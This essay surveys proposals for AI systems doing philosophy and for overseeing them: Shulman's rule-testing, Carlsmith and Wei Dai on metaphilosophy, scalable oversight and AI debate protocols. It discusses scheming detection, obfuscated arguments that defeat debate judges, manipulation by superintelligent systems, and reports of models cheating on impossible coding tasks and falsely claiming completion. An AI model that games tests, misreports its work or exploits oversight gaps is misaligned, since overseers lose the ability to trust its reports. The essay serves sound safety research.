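Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes looking for good rules of reasoning where people can check the answers. He described the idea in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and produces a podcast. Developers would:

1. Write down rules for forming beliefs, such as asking whether one would judge the evidence the same way if it favoured the other political side.
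2. Train AI systems to follow different sets of these rules, using other AI systems to judge whether an answer complies.
3. Score each set on questions with knowable answers, and keep the one that does best.
4. Put the uncheckable questions to systems that follow the winning rules.

The rules have to be few and simple. Otherwise someone could disguise a list of preferred answers as a method. Shulman would also train an AI system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until its attempts fail.

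Scientists have already tested some rules of inquiry in this way. According to Shulman, only about half of the results in prestigious journals may hold up when someone repeats the study. One reform is the Registered Report, in which a journal agrees to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Shulman says these studies have held up about as well as claimed. Scientists did not have to agree about which hypotheses are true to make this reform.

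Philosophical questions are further from the data, so Shulman also proposes harder tests, such as whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. Such tests are scarce because there has been only one history. Training a system on the right answers about quantum mechanics also gives it hints about nuclear weapons, so predicting nuclear weapons becomes a less useful test.

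In Adelstein's version, developers train several superintelligent systems (ones far more capable than people) with different "epistemic constitutions". One might put more weight on intuitions about cases and another on simple general principles. He would then ask the systems that were most accurate on checkable questions to answer the uncheckable ones, perhaps combining several answers to reduce the effect of any one system's quirks. He calls this arguably the most promising plan, but it assumes that the best ways of reasoning about checkable questions also work best for uncheckable ones. He accepts that this could be false, especially in ethics, where reaching the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

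One reply in the comments at Forethought was to add test questions whose answers can't be checked but on which people are already confident, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. But somebody has to choose these questions, and physicalists and their opponents would want different ones. The commenter who had raised the objection also wanted people to ask whether the systems' rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves, which is another philosophical judgement.

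The plan looks most useful for disputes that mix moral claims with factual ones. Shulman gave 80,000 Hours a historical example, because any current one would offend somebody. People who wanted to keep women out of certain professions argued that women didn't want to enter them, which would have made the ban pointless. They also made false predictions about what would happen to society. A system that was reliable about facts would have removed much of the support for their position without settling any deep question of ethics. It would help less with the dispute about philosophical zombies, because both sides can accept all the same physical facts.

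### Human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith asks for systems that are good at the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection, whether or not it is objectively correct. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself.

Carlsmith is interested in how people extend a concept to unfamiliar cases. People learn words such as "honest" from ordinary examples and then have to decide whether the words apply to something new. This is similar to the problem AI researchers call out-of-distribution generalisation, in which a system must handle situations unlike those it trained on. Advanced AI systems will meet many such situations, partly because they will have information and abilities that no person has had.

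There may be no single correct way to extend a concept. Carlsmith's example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will disagree, and even people with the same values could develop them in ways that lead to different answers. They may still care whether an AI system extends the concept their way. But they can't fully describe their way, which is probably complicated and might have been different if human psychology had been different. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, similarly doubts whether anyone understands philosophical method well enough to teach it. Carlsmith concludes that teaching AI systems philosophy may be more like raising them in a culture than teaching them science. There are many cultures, and he leaves open whose philosophy a system should learn.

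According to the notes to his Forethought interview, Adelstein leans towards telling AI systems to do what is objectively good, though he expects this to converge eventually with what people would want on reflection. If the two don't converge, a system that discovered a moral truth people would reject even after long reflection would succeed by Adelstein's standard but fail by Carlsmith's.

### Capability and disposition

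Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to do human-like philosophy well from the disposition to do it when making decisions. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to get the capability by default, since a system better than people at everything would also be better at working out how people would extend their concepts. But such a system might know exactly what people would count as honest and still act on some other standard.

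Carlsmith tentatively gives two reasons why the disposition could be harder to instil in philosophy than elsewhere. The first is that a system is less likely to pick up a specifically human way of extending moral concepts from training on related problems. If there is an objectively good way to assess the safety of a new technology, a system may learn it from such training, and even an alien species might arrive at it. The second is that philosophy provides less feedback. People can't yet check a forecast about 2040, but they can test the forecaster's methods on shorter-term forecasts. In ethics, they can learn what others came to believe, but not whether those beliefs were right.

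The distinction is clear in principle but can be hard to apply. When Opus 4 misjudged the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia, it may have been unable to recognize that its own observation defeated the critique, or it may have had the ability and not used it. Carlsmith grants that capability matters too if people need good philosophy from AI systems before superintelligence arrives.

### Manipulation, and what can wait

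Carlsmith's main example of a concept that AI systems must extend correctly to new cases is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but an emotional speech may or may not be, depending on details that philosophers haven't worked out. A superintelligent system could predict how a person would respond to almost anything it said, far better than a parent can with a child or an advertiser with a customer. It would therefore constantly have to choose among ways of speaking whose effects it could foresee. Carlsmith thinks that if such systems systematically manipulated people, the result could be a permanent catastrophe.

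The system often couldn't solve this by asking someone. The situation might be too complicated for anyone to understand, or there might be no time. Asking could itself be manipulative. Suppose the system can predict that a person will approve of its plan if it describes the benefits first, but object if it describes the risks first. It has to decide which order is fair before it can ask her.

Carlsmith doesn't think all of philosophy is so urgent. He wants systems that follow instructions and don't turn against people, and he rejects the idea that developers must build a system they could trust to rule the universe, which would need exactly the right values. Recognizing that killing everyone is forbidden doesn't require a subtle theory. Many borderline cases also matter less because they are borderline. People who value life can probably tolerate uncertainty about whether a self-copying pattern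 in a computer program is alive. People already make many philosophical mistakes and often recover from them. Carlsmith accepts that a good future probably requires correct views about consciousness and ethics, but he thinks people don't need those views now, or even a settled procedure for reaching them.

He therefore suggests building safe systems first and then using them to help with the harder philosophy, such as how to govern the settlement of space. Work on manipulation can't wait until then, because the systems that help with this research could already manipulate the researchers.

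Carlsmith recommends training AI systems on examples of people extending a concept while making a real decision, rather than on the theoretical arguments of most academic papers. He would also let AI systems reflect on their principles, and perhaps modify themselves, in a secure test environment, and study the results. Developers could run that experiment without knowing the right philosophical answers, though they would still have to decide whether they endorsed the results.

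## The case for understanding philosophical method first

All of these training proposals depend on somebody recognising good philosophy, although nobody can say exactly what makes it good. Wei Dai thinks AI researchers should take this gap much more seriously. He wants more work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how its methods work, before AI systems have to make decisions that depend on philosophy. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, gives his main reason in a few paragraphs, which one can reconstruct like this:

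1. A good long-run future depends on getting many philosophical questions right.
2. These questions are very hard for people to answer.
3. There are five known ways to get the answers, or to stay safe until someone has them.
4. Each of them is likely to go wrong, because AI developers compete, people struggle to coordinate, and human values are easy to corrupt.
5. Therefore, even if developers solve every other problem in AI safety, the future could still lose much of its value.

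The first premise is hard to avoid, though it sounds grandiose. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), Dai considered an AI system that settles space on humanity's behalf. It would need an account of what is valuable, which depends on ethics and on what consciousness is. It would also need a sound theory of rational decisions, or it could repeat the same mistake forever. One reader said he would be happy with a system that improved life on Earth and left the rest of the universe for later. Dai asked how such a system would stop people from running "private hell simulations". Doing so would require identifying which simulations contain anyone who can suffer, so even the modest plan needs some philosophy.

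The step to the conclusion is weaker, because it needs the unstated premise that no easier way exists. A commenter, Shmi, objected that this was an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had never claimed his list was complete, and that failing to find an easy way after searching is some evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi agreed, but gave a counterexample from physics. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, had a mathematical flaw that led Soviet physicists to reject the whole approach for years. It still became the most precise theory in physics, although Shmi said it was still inconsistent. AI safety might also succeed on unfinished foundations.

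Even if each way is unlikely to work, the chance that at least one works can be high. If five independent ways each had a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Dai gives no numbers, but he could fairly answer that the ways aren't independent. Competition between developers would undermine most of them at once, and the world can't both halt technological progress and continue it.

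### Five ways for AI to go right

The table combines the list in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* with drawbacks that Dai mentions there and elsewhere.

| Way | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Solve the important philosophical problems first and program in the answers | Philosophers have worked on some of them for centuries, and developers would have to foresee every problem the system might ever meet |
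| Understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and program that in | Few people have tried, with no visible progress |
| Have the system learn philosophy from people, or consult simulated people | Developers can't easily test a process they don't understand |
| Halt technological progress after AI but before space settlement, and spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy | Everyone would have to cooperate the whole time |
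| Build systems that accept correction from their users, and rely on enough users to care about philosophy | The systems could corrupt their users' values before anyone has the answers |

Dai started with the first three. Other people suggested the last two, which made him slightly more optimistic. He isn't committed to the figure of thousands of years, but thinks people will probably need at least a hundred.

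### Questions without a method

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they face a confusing question and have no established method for answering it. Because philosophy is slow, people have had more success using it to find methods than to answer questions directly. For example, they used it to work out how science should proceed, then left the individual problems to scientists. Dai hopes philosophers can also find a method for philosophy itself.

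He suspects that, unlike in mathematics, no fixed number of objections and replies would settle every philosophical question. He compares philosophy to a kind of computer Jürgen Schmidhuber described, which can revise its earlier answers. Such a computer solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct.

An example shows why this is frustrating. Suppose a program has to determine whether a second program will ever stop running. It answers "no", runs the second program, and changes its answer to "yes" if that program stops. Its last answer is always right, but as long as the answer is "no", nobody can tell whether it is final. A philosopher who has answered every known objection to her theory is in a similar position, because the next objection may refute the theory.

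The comparison favors philosophy by assuming that philosophers would reach the truth if they worked long enough. The small net changes in Bourget and Chalmers's surveys provide little evidence for that assumption, though a decade is a short time by Dai's standards.

Dai also links philosophy to how people handle unfamiliar situations. Someone who wonders for the first time whether insects deserve moral concern can notice that she is confused and start to think. Dai wrote in 2019 that machine-learning systems extrapolate more or less at random in such situations. That description is too harsh for the language models in the Counterexample Game, but they might not have changed definitions to suit bad counterexamples if they had been able to detect their own confusion.

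### Black boxes and white boxes

Dai's 2013 post distinguishes two ways to build a system that can do philosophy for itself. A black-box system uses the minds of human philosophers, for example by simulating them, and its builders don't need to understand what doing philosophy is. To build a white-box system, people must understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm. For this approach, Dai would like to understand "doing philosophy" at least as well as people now understand "doing math" or "doing science".

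Under this classification, training a model on philosophers' writing or grades is closer to the black-box approach. Adelstein's escalating ladder and Carlsmith's plan to raise AI systems in a human philosophical culture are too.

Dai had two worries about black boxes in 2013. One was that some designs would have to become superhumanly powerful before they could run the simulated philosophers, so nobody could test them safely, and they might do damage before acquiring any philosophical skill. This applies less to language models, which people can question about free will at every stage of their development. The other worry, which still applies, was that it is hard to test and debug something you don't understand. A developer can compare a model's answers with those of human philosophers, but this won't help with problems that no philosopher has thought of yet.

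The 2019 post explains in more detail why copying philosophers might fail. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- A: proposing new ideas, arguments and objections
- B: evaluating the existing ones
- C: changing, in response to them, how one does A and B

Dai allows that it might work to train a model to do B and then search for the arguments it scores most highly, but he isn't confident that one can safely leave out A and C, which are harder to learn. There are few examples of A to learn from, and C happens inside a philosopher's head. For example, a philosopher who reads Gettier may start looking for lucky guesses in every theory she meets. Her later papers will contain the resulting objections, but they probably won't describe how her thinking changed.

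This is a good reason not to equate grading arguments with doing philosophy, but a weaker reason to think that a model can't learn the rest. Graduate students also know their teachers' thinking only through papers and conversation, and some become better philosophers than their teachers. Dai could reply that students already have the same kind of brain as their teachers, which fills in what the papers leave out. Nobody knows how much of this a language model recovers from human writing.

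### Badly drawn hands

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024), Dai compared doing philosophy to generating hands, a notorious weakness of early image models. Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could produce beautiful landscapes but also hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Hands take many poses, are often partly hidden, and usually occupy only a small part of a picture, so the models had little good material to learn from.

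Dai thinks philosophy has the same problem that hands posed for image models, since good philosophy makes up a tiny share of the text that models learn from, and much of what people call philosophy is no help. But developers could take more photographs of hands and understood their anatomy, and anyone could see when a picture was wrong. Philosophy has none of these advantages. Dai later noted that image models had become much better at hands, as one would expect on his account.

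Another commenter, Wentworth, suggested that the landscapes might have been just as bad as the hands, and that people notice odd hands more easily. Dai answered that no human artist who could paint such landscapes would get the number of fingers wrong. If Wentworth is right, the comparison is more worrying than Dai intended, because philosophy written by AI would be like the landscapes, with mistakes that few people are equipped to see.

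The analogy shows that a system can be very good at one task and poor at another that looks closely related, but it doesn't show how far philosophy will fall behind. Dai discussed that question with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought in a June 2026 interview about whether leading AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

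### Illegible problems

The interview also covered what Dai calls illegible problems, a term he defined in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can see it, which makes them unlikely to allow an AI system's release until it is solved. An illegible problem is too obscure for them to see, so they may allow the release while it is still unsolved.

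When safety researchers solve a legible problem, they remove an obstacle to release, which leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai argues that work on highly legible problems can therefore do more harm than good, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as valuable as solving it. In *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, from the same month, he wrote that the problem of AI philosophical competence is "largely still illegible and hence neglected".

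One commenter doubted that leaders would wait for solutions even to legible problems. In 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems regardless, then solving a legible problem doesn't speed up release, and Dai's reason for avoiding such work no longer applies. But making the philosophical problem legible wouldn't delay release either. The commenter also suggested that obscure problems may be obscure mostly because they matter less.

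The problem is neglected, at least in Dai's experience. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he described four unnamed people he knew who had thought about it. One expected the first advanced AI system to hand philosophical questions over to digital copies of human minds. Another had a solution but was too busy to write it up. A third kept the subject in the back of their mind while doing other work, and the fourth thought it important but was better suited to something else.

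### An attempt at a definition

Few people have tried to write down what a white-box system would need. Ruthenis makes one attempt in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning essay on the website of the research group AI Impacts. Like Dai, he starts by treating philosophy as the study of confusing questions. He proposes that its central activity is finding a new set of concepts, which he calls an ontology, that divides some part of reality into pieces people can study separately. Chemists have atoms, molecules and reactions, and economists have agents, resources and trades. Once a subject has such concepts, it leaves philosophy and becomes its own field.

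A good ontology should be compact, lead to accurate predictions and cover the whole domain. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. This required phlogiston to have positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals, which become heavier when they burn. The theory described each experiment after the fact but didn't generalise.

Ruthenis borrows a formal version of this idea from John Wentworth's research on abstraction. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about a system, and let H be a summary in terms of the new concepts. H is a good summary if, for each fact Lᵢ:

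P(Lᵢ | H, all the other facts) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

Once someone knows the summary H, she can learn almost nothing more about Lᵢ from the other details. For a spinning gear, H would include its speed and its material. Examining one piece of the gear would help someone predict the next piece, because both are made of the same metal, but it would add very little if she already knew H. On Ruthenis's account, finding H is philosophical reasoning, while applying a known H is ordinary science or engineering.

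He defines wisdom as the ability to predict how well one's own ways of thinking will work. His example is a person reading in bed at 1 a.m. who reasons that another fifteen minutes will do no harm. Last week the same reasoning kept her up until 6:40, so it would be wise to distrust it and go to sleep.

Ruthenis hopes that definitions like these would let people measure success and failure in philosophy. They would work for phlogiston, because chemists can weigh metals. For the analysis of knowledge, the facts would presumably be judgements about cases, and H would be a definition that accounts for them. Justified true belief is compact, but its accuracy depends on whether the facts include the verdict that Smith lacks knowledge. A grader would have to settle that dispute before applying the test. Physicalists and their opponents can predict all the same observations, so predictive accuracy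 wouldn't distinguish between their views.

Ruthenis acknowledges that the formula is difficult to apply to ethics, where the facts are moral feelings. Someone has to decide which feelings to count, for example whether to include those of violent criminals, and he grants that this decision brings in an "ought". The formula therefore leaves out much of moral philosophy.

He also treats lasting disagreement about H as a sign that no proposed H is correct. That standard would rule out every disputed position in philosophy, including any true ones. Much good philosophy also introduces no new concepts. For example, the successful critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument consisted only of pointing out what one of its premises implies.

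The definition of wisdom has a similar limit. Ruthenis considers a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. A wise person, he says, would realise that people would stop going to hospital if surgeons did this. That prediction is sensible and testable. But a philosopher will stipulate that nobody finds out and ask whether the killing is still wrong.

Ruthenis calls his formulas tentative and some of his speculations "fairly shaky". The formulas describe how a science gets started better than they describe ethics or the study of consciousness. Nobody could use them to grade an essay on the zombie argument without first taking a side on the argument.

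### Whether people would notice a bad AI philosopher

A commenter on Dai's post about hands argued that incompetence, unlike deception, is easy to see. People wouldn't employ AI systems as mathematicians if the systems were bad at mathematics, so they wouldn't give power to systems that were bad at philosophy either. The commenter added that bad economic policy can also look good, so if that is the trouble with bad philosophy, researchers should work on the general problem.

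Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but that a philosophical mistake could be permanent. For example, groups might use new technology to lock in their current values as a sign of loyalty to a religion or ideology. He also expects developers to train AI systems to persuade, and doubts that people will know how to defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments.

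His argument still holds after this reply, but its strength depends on how well people can judge philosophy. People can notice crude mistakes, as Cooper's group did when Opus 4 praised the bad Aunt Dahlia critique. Mistakes that experts would miss are a harder problem, and Dai doesn't claim to know how common they will be. He told the commenter that he was "pretty uncertain", and that the uncertainty itself leaves a lot of risk.

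### Whether philosophy needs a faculty of its own

Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is one science among others. It has few experiments, but so does mathematics, and he thinks philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. That would support the idea that philosophical competence comes with general intelligence. Ruthenis reaches a similar conclusion by another route, since he thinks any efficient general intelligence would need to invent new concepts. (He doubted that language models could do so, but he was writing before OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026, so that verdict needs fresh evidence.)

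Dai answers that people have explicit accounts of how mathematics and science work, but nothing comparable for philosophy. Mathematics has formal axioms for sets, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every explanation a computer could run and gives shorter ones more weight. Dai admits that both accounts are imperfect.

This answer doesn't fully support his argument. Newton and Darwin did excellent science long before anyone had formalised induction, so people, and perhaps AI systems, can be good at something without an explicit account of it. Such an account is more useful for checking whether they are good at it than for making them good at it.

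Dai's argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on a special faculty. It only requires that developers put more effort into technical skill than into philosophy, or that technical mistakes be easier to correct. Dai pointed out in 2019 that the economy invests far more in technology than in philosophy, and he expected AI developers to do the same. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the gap might shrink instead. He suggested that people are only just capable of philosophy, so AI systems may have more room to improve on them there than in technical work. He called his own intuitions about this "extremely fragile and probably wrong".

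### Whether there is a correct method to find

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* wondered whether there is any right way to do philosophy. The commenter suggested that people might just make things up based on their upbringing and surroundings, and that there may be no correct method, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it.

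If philosophy has no correct method, the white-box plan would be seriously damaged, since there would be no such method to program in. The argument from philosophical difficulty would survive, but its first premise would be about answers that people would endorse rather than true ones. As Carlsmith argues, people would still care how an AI system extends their concepts. Another commenter argued that this makes the work more urgent, because a smarter AI system couldn't discover a correct method for people, so they need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand questions over.

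### Whether it is enough to take the next steps well

Like Carlsmith, Shah would build safe systems first and leave the hardest philosophy until those systems can help. He was most optimistic about systems that accept correction, provided enough of the people overseeing them care about philosophy. A commenter, William_S, suggested that finding the best possible future might require complete answers to philosophical questions, while finding a pretty good one might require much less.

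One difficulty Dai raised is that AI companies compete for customers, so their systems may answer to ordinary users who don't care about philosophy, not to careful overseers. He also doubts, as Carlsmith does, that a system could safely ask people about every hard decision. Dai's example is an AI system that has to decide whom to ally with, how to respond to threats, or how to treat other AI systems, for a user who has never thought about such things.

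These are good reasons to doubt that the plan will work automatically. Shah replied that many of these problems would arise without AI too, and that the overseers could ask the system to help with them, including with metaphilosophy. Dai objected that metaphilosophy is itself philosophy. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI systems match human abilities, the systems probably won't help much either.

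Shah's best point was his reply to this: if metaphilosophy is too hard for such systems, it is presumably too hard for people today as well, and if it isn't, the systems could help whether or not anyone had worked on it beforehand. Dai retreated to the claim that using machine learning to speed up philosophy is risky because nobody knows how to do it well. That is a reason to start early, but a much weaker one than the claim that AI systems couldn't help.

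William_S accepted the argument as a case for putting more effort into philosophy, but not as proof that efforts to reach a pretty good future will fail without great philosophical progress. Dai conceded "a significant chance" that people will get lucky and find that the necessary philosophy isn't so hard. He told Shah he didn't object to work on systems that accept correction, as long as nobody praised it so strongly that others stopped looking at alternatives.

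## Whether people can judge philosophy better than their own

Most plans for getting philosophical help from AI systems depend on people recognising better philosophy than they could have written. Adelstein's escalating ladder relies on this ability at its first rung, and so does a philosopher who asks an assistant for thirty objections and keeps the good ones. If people have this ability, AI systems could improve philosophy even without an answer key, but otherwise graders will reward whatever sounds good to them.

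In many subjects, judging is clearly easier than producing. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but they can quickly check that 83 × 97 works. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of someone who couldn't make an oddly built robot do a backflip but can still see whether it has done one.

People can sometimes recognise good philosophical work that they might not have produced themselves. Most philosophers who read Gettier's counterexamples could see that they worked, and raters in the Counterexample Game often recognised a good counterexample at once. In both examples, though, someone had already pointed out the flaw. It is much harder to judge that an argument has no flaw. A reader who finds no mistake may have missed one, and she can reduce that doubt only by searching for objections, which is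 a large part of producing philosophy.

### Research that people can only think about

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith asks whether AI systems could take over alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He thinks the answer depends largely on how people evaluate the work. Sometimes they can watch a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, they can run experiments or use formal methods as mathematicians do. In conceptual research they can do neither in time, so they have to think, argue and reach a view.

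Carlsmith classifies research by how people check it, regardless of how much insight it took. Einstein's theory of relativity required a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

Carlsmith considers the human record in conceptual research weak because disagreements last so long. He also sees reason for hope, since AI systems would only have to match the best human work, and analytic philosophers agree fairly well about which work is good. But he thinks their remaining disagreement about quality is a reason for pessimism.

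People also judge human work partly by where it came from. A reader who can't check every step of a colleague's paper may still know that the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith compares this to a detective hearing an alibi. A detailed and consistent story is good evidence from an ordinary suspect, but not from one clever enough to invent all the details. An essay on free will may therefore deserve less trust if it comes from a system trained to please its readers, even if a person could have written the same words.

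He plans to automate the experimental part of alignment research first, then use the automated labour to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual part. For example, AI researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't detect them, and test which kinds of help let those people succeed. They could also withhold recent string theory results from an AI system's training and see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce the results.

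This order of work is sensible because the experiments would have answer keys, which philosophy lacks. Carlsmith admits that the methods may not go far. He doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate new string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. Philosophers might likewise be unable to evaluate AI philosophy that is far enough beyond their own.

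### How mistakes get past the reviewers

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea from the AI researcher Jan Leike. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise pictures of buses, even though nobody can fully specify what makes something a picture of a bus. The dangerous tasks are those that people systematically misjudge, because adding more graders with the same bias won't correct the error.

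Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps establish that the next is safe. Researchers want to know whether the new system is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. They can't safely find out by giving it dangerous powers, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and judge what the results imply. If human graders get that judgement wrong, training can teach the same mistake to the AI systems doing the research, and human reviewers will overlook it in those systems' work.

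People can also make mistakes when they combine results that are individually correct. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is scheming. She then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and would provide no evidence either way if it were false. If she still thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, the chance of scheming is about 5%, about fifty times higher.

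Bowkis and colleagues expect such mistakes to be harder to spot in AI research than in human research, partly because AI systems are trained on people's approval. If a system makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can notice 90 of them, training could remove those 90. Reviewers would then find nothing wrong with work that still contained the other ten. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, use concepts that people don't understand, or produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. The mistakes that reviewers missed would accumulate. For instance, an AI system might design a flawed test of honesty, and other systems might spend years improving their scores on it.

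Their evidence from current models supports only part of this. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. These figures show that training leaves some bad habits in place, but researchers could measure these habits because they knew the tasks were impossible.

Scientists have often corrected their own bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't rely on this process, because a mistaken assessment could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrected it. Philosophers have more time to correct their mistakes, but they don't have comparable experiments to help them do it.

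One remedy would be to train AI systems on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. Another is to improve human judgement, for example through training and structured deliberation. Discussion removed most of the large disagreements among Cooper's raters, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such measures will be enough. They put more hope in scalable oversight, which would divide a hard judgement into easier ones that people could check. But some of the smaller judgements would still be fuzzy, and there is no good existing method for recombining answers that depend on one another.

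### Debate between AI systems

The best-developed way to help a judge who is weaker than the systems she supervises is debate. If she can't find the flaw in an argument but would recognise it once someone pointed it out, a second AI system can do the pointing. In the version proposed by Irving and colleagues:

1. Two AI systems receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
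3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of passports herself or compare every possible destination. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested separately in each setting.

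They also proved a result about idealised debates. A judge with limited time can directly verify an answer that comes with a short proof. By watching two perfect debaters, she can settle a far larger class of questions, including some that would take her an astronomical number of steps to work through herself. (In the language of complexity theory, debate takes her from the class NP to the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.)

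For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. Bob asks how many she counts in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part. They repeat this for about 20 rounds, until only one number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore find an error in Alice's count by doing some addition and testing one number.

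The proof assumes that Bob can always tell which half is wrong and that the judge's final check is reliable. The second assumption is harder to meet in philosophy. If a debate about physicalism comes down to whether zombies are conceivable, the judge can't check that the way she can check whether 999,983 is prime. Irving and colleagues note that debating a coin flip is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin, and a philosophical debate that ends in a disputed intuition has much the same problem. The debate could still help the judge see which intuition the argument depends on.

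### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The assumption about Bob can also fail. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported tests in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

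They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claiming that RSA-2048 is prime can pick a number X and assert that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one assertion is false, but an honest opponent doesn't know where the factors are. If she guesses, the dishonest debater splits the range again, and she has to keep guessing. The debate will almost certainly end on a true claim, such as that a particular number doesn't divide RSA-2048.

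Suppose the judge is assessing an argument with 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. She has time to check 20 steps, and neither debater can tell her which ones to choose. There is a 98% chance that all 20 will be correct, compared with 100% if the argument were sound. If she began by thinking a sound argument and a flawed one equally likely, finding 20 correct steps would lower the probability of a flaw only from 50% to about 49.5%.

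Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain why factors are so hard to find. They were more worried about their physics problems. There, a debater defending a wrong answer can pick a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater argues for that claim, then picks another. After ten such claims, about five are likely to be false, and the debater doesn't need to know which. Barnes and Christiano found they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

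A related difficulty is that honest experts can't always explain their judgements. Barnes and Christiano think people are justified in being 90% confident of something far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A philosopher who has seen hundreds of thought experiments may sense that one has gone wrong. But she needs an explicit reason to persuade the judge, and the one she gives may be weaker evidence than her experience.

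Another of their techniques looks especially useful for philosophy. Whenever a debater makes a claim, the organisers save a copy of the system. The opponent can later ask this copy, which has no record of the later debate, what it meant by the claim. This would make it difficult for a defender of the zombie argument to switch between the two senses of "conceivable".

### Letting the critic be unsure

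*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why the debaters often can't avoid hidden flaws by writing out the whole argument in a form that people can check. The written-out argument may be impossibly long, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's job instead. Alice still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob now estimates how likely each claim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. She earns points if she is right about the direction.

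Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. To gain an advantage, Alice would have to pick a claim whose probability he has badly misjudged and know whether his estimate is too high or too low, which she can't do reliably. Under the old rules, Bob would usually have lost because he couldn't name the false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can, on average, beat dishonest arguments using computing power comparable to Alice's. Three of the paper's present authors found and corrected a mistake in how an early version of the proof defined a stable argument.

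The protocol may also reject some good arguments. An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, up to a sixth of the studies could be worthless without changing what the majority found. An argument that needs all ten of its premises is more fragile, because a 2% doubt about each can add up to a 20% doubt about the conclusion. Philosophical arguments for surprising conclusions often depend on many premises in this way. The protocol also ends with a human judgement, which the proof assumes is correct.

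### Tests with known answers

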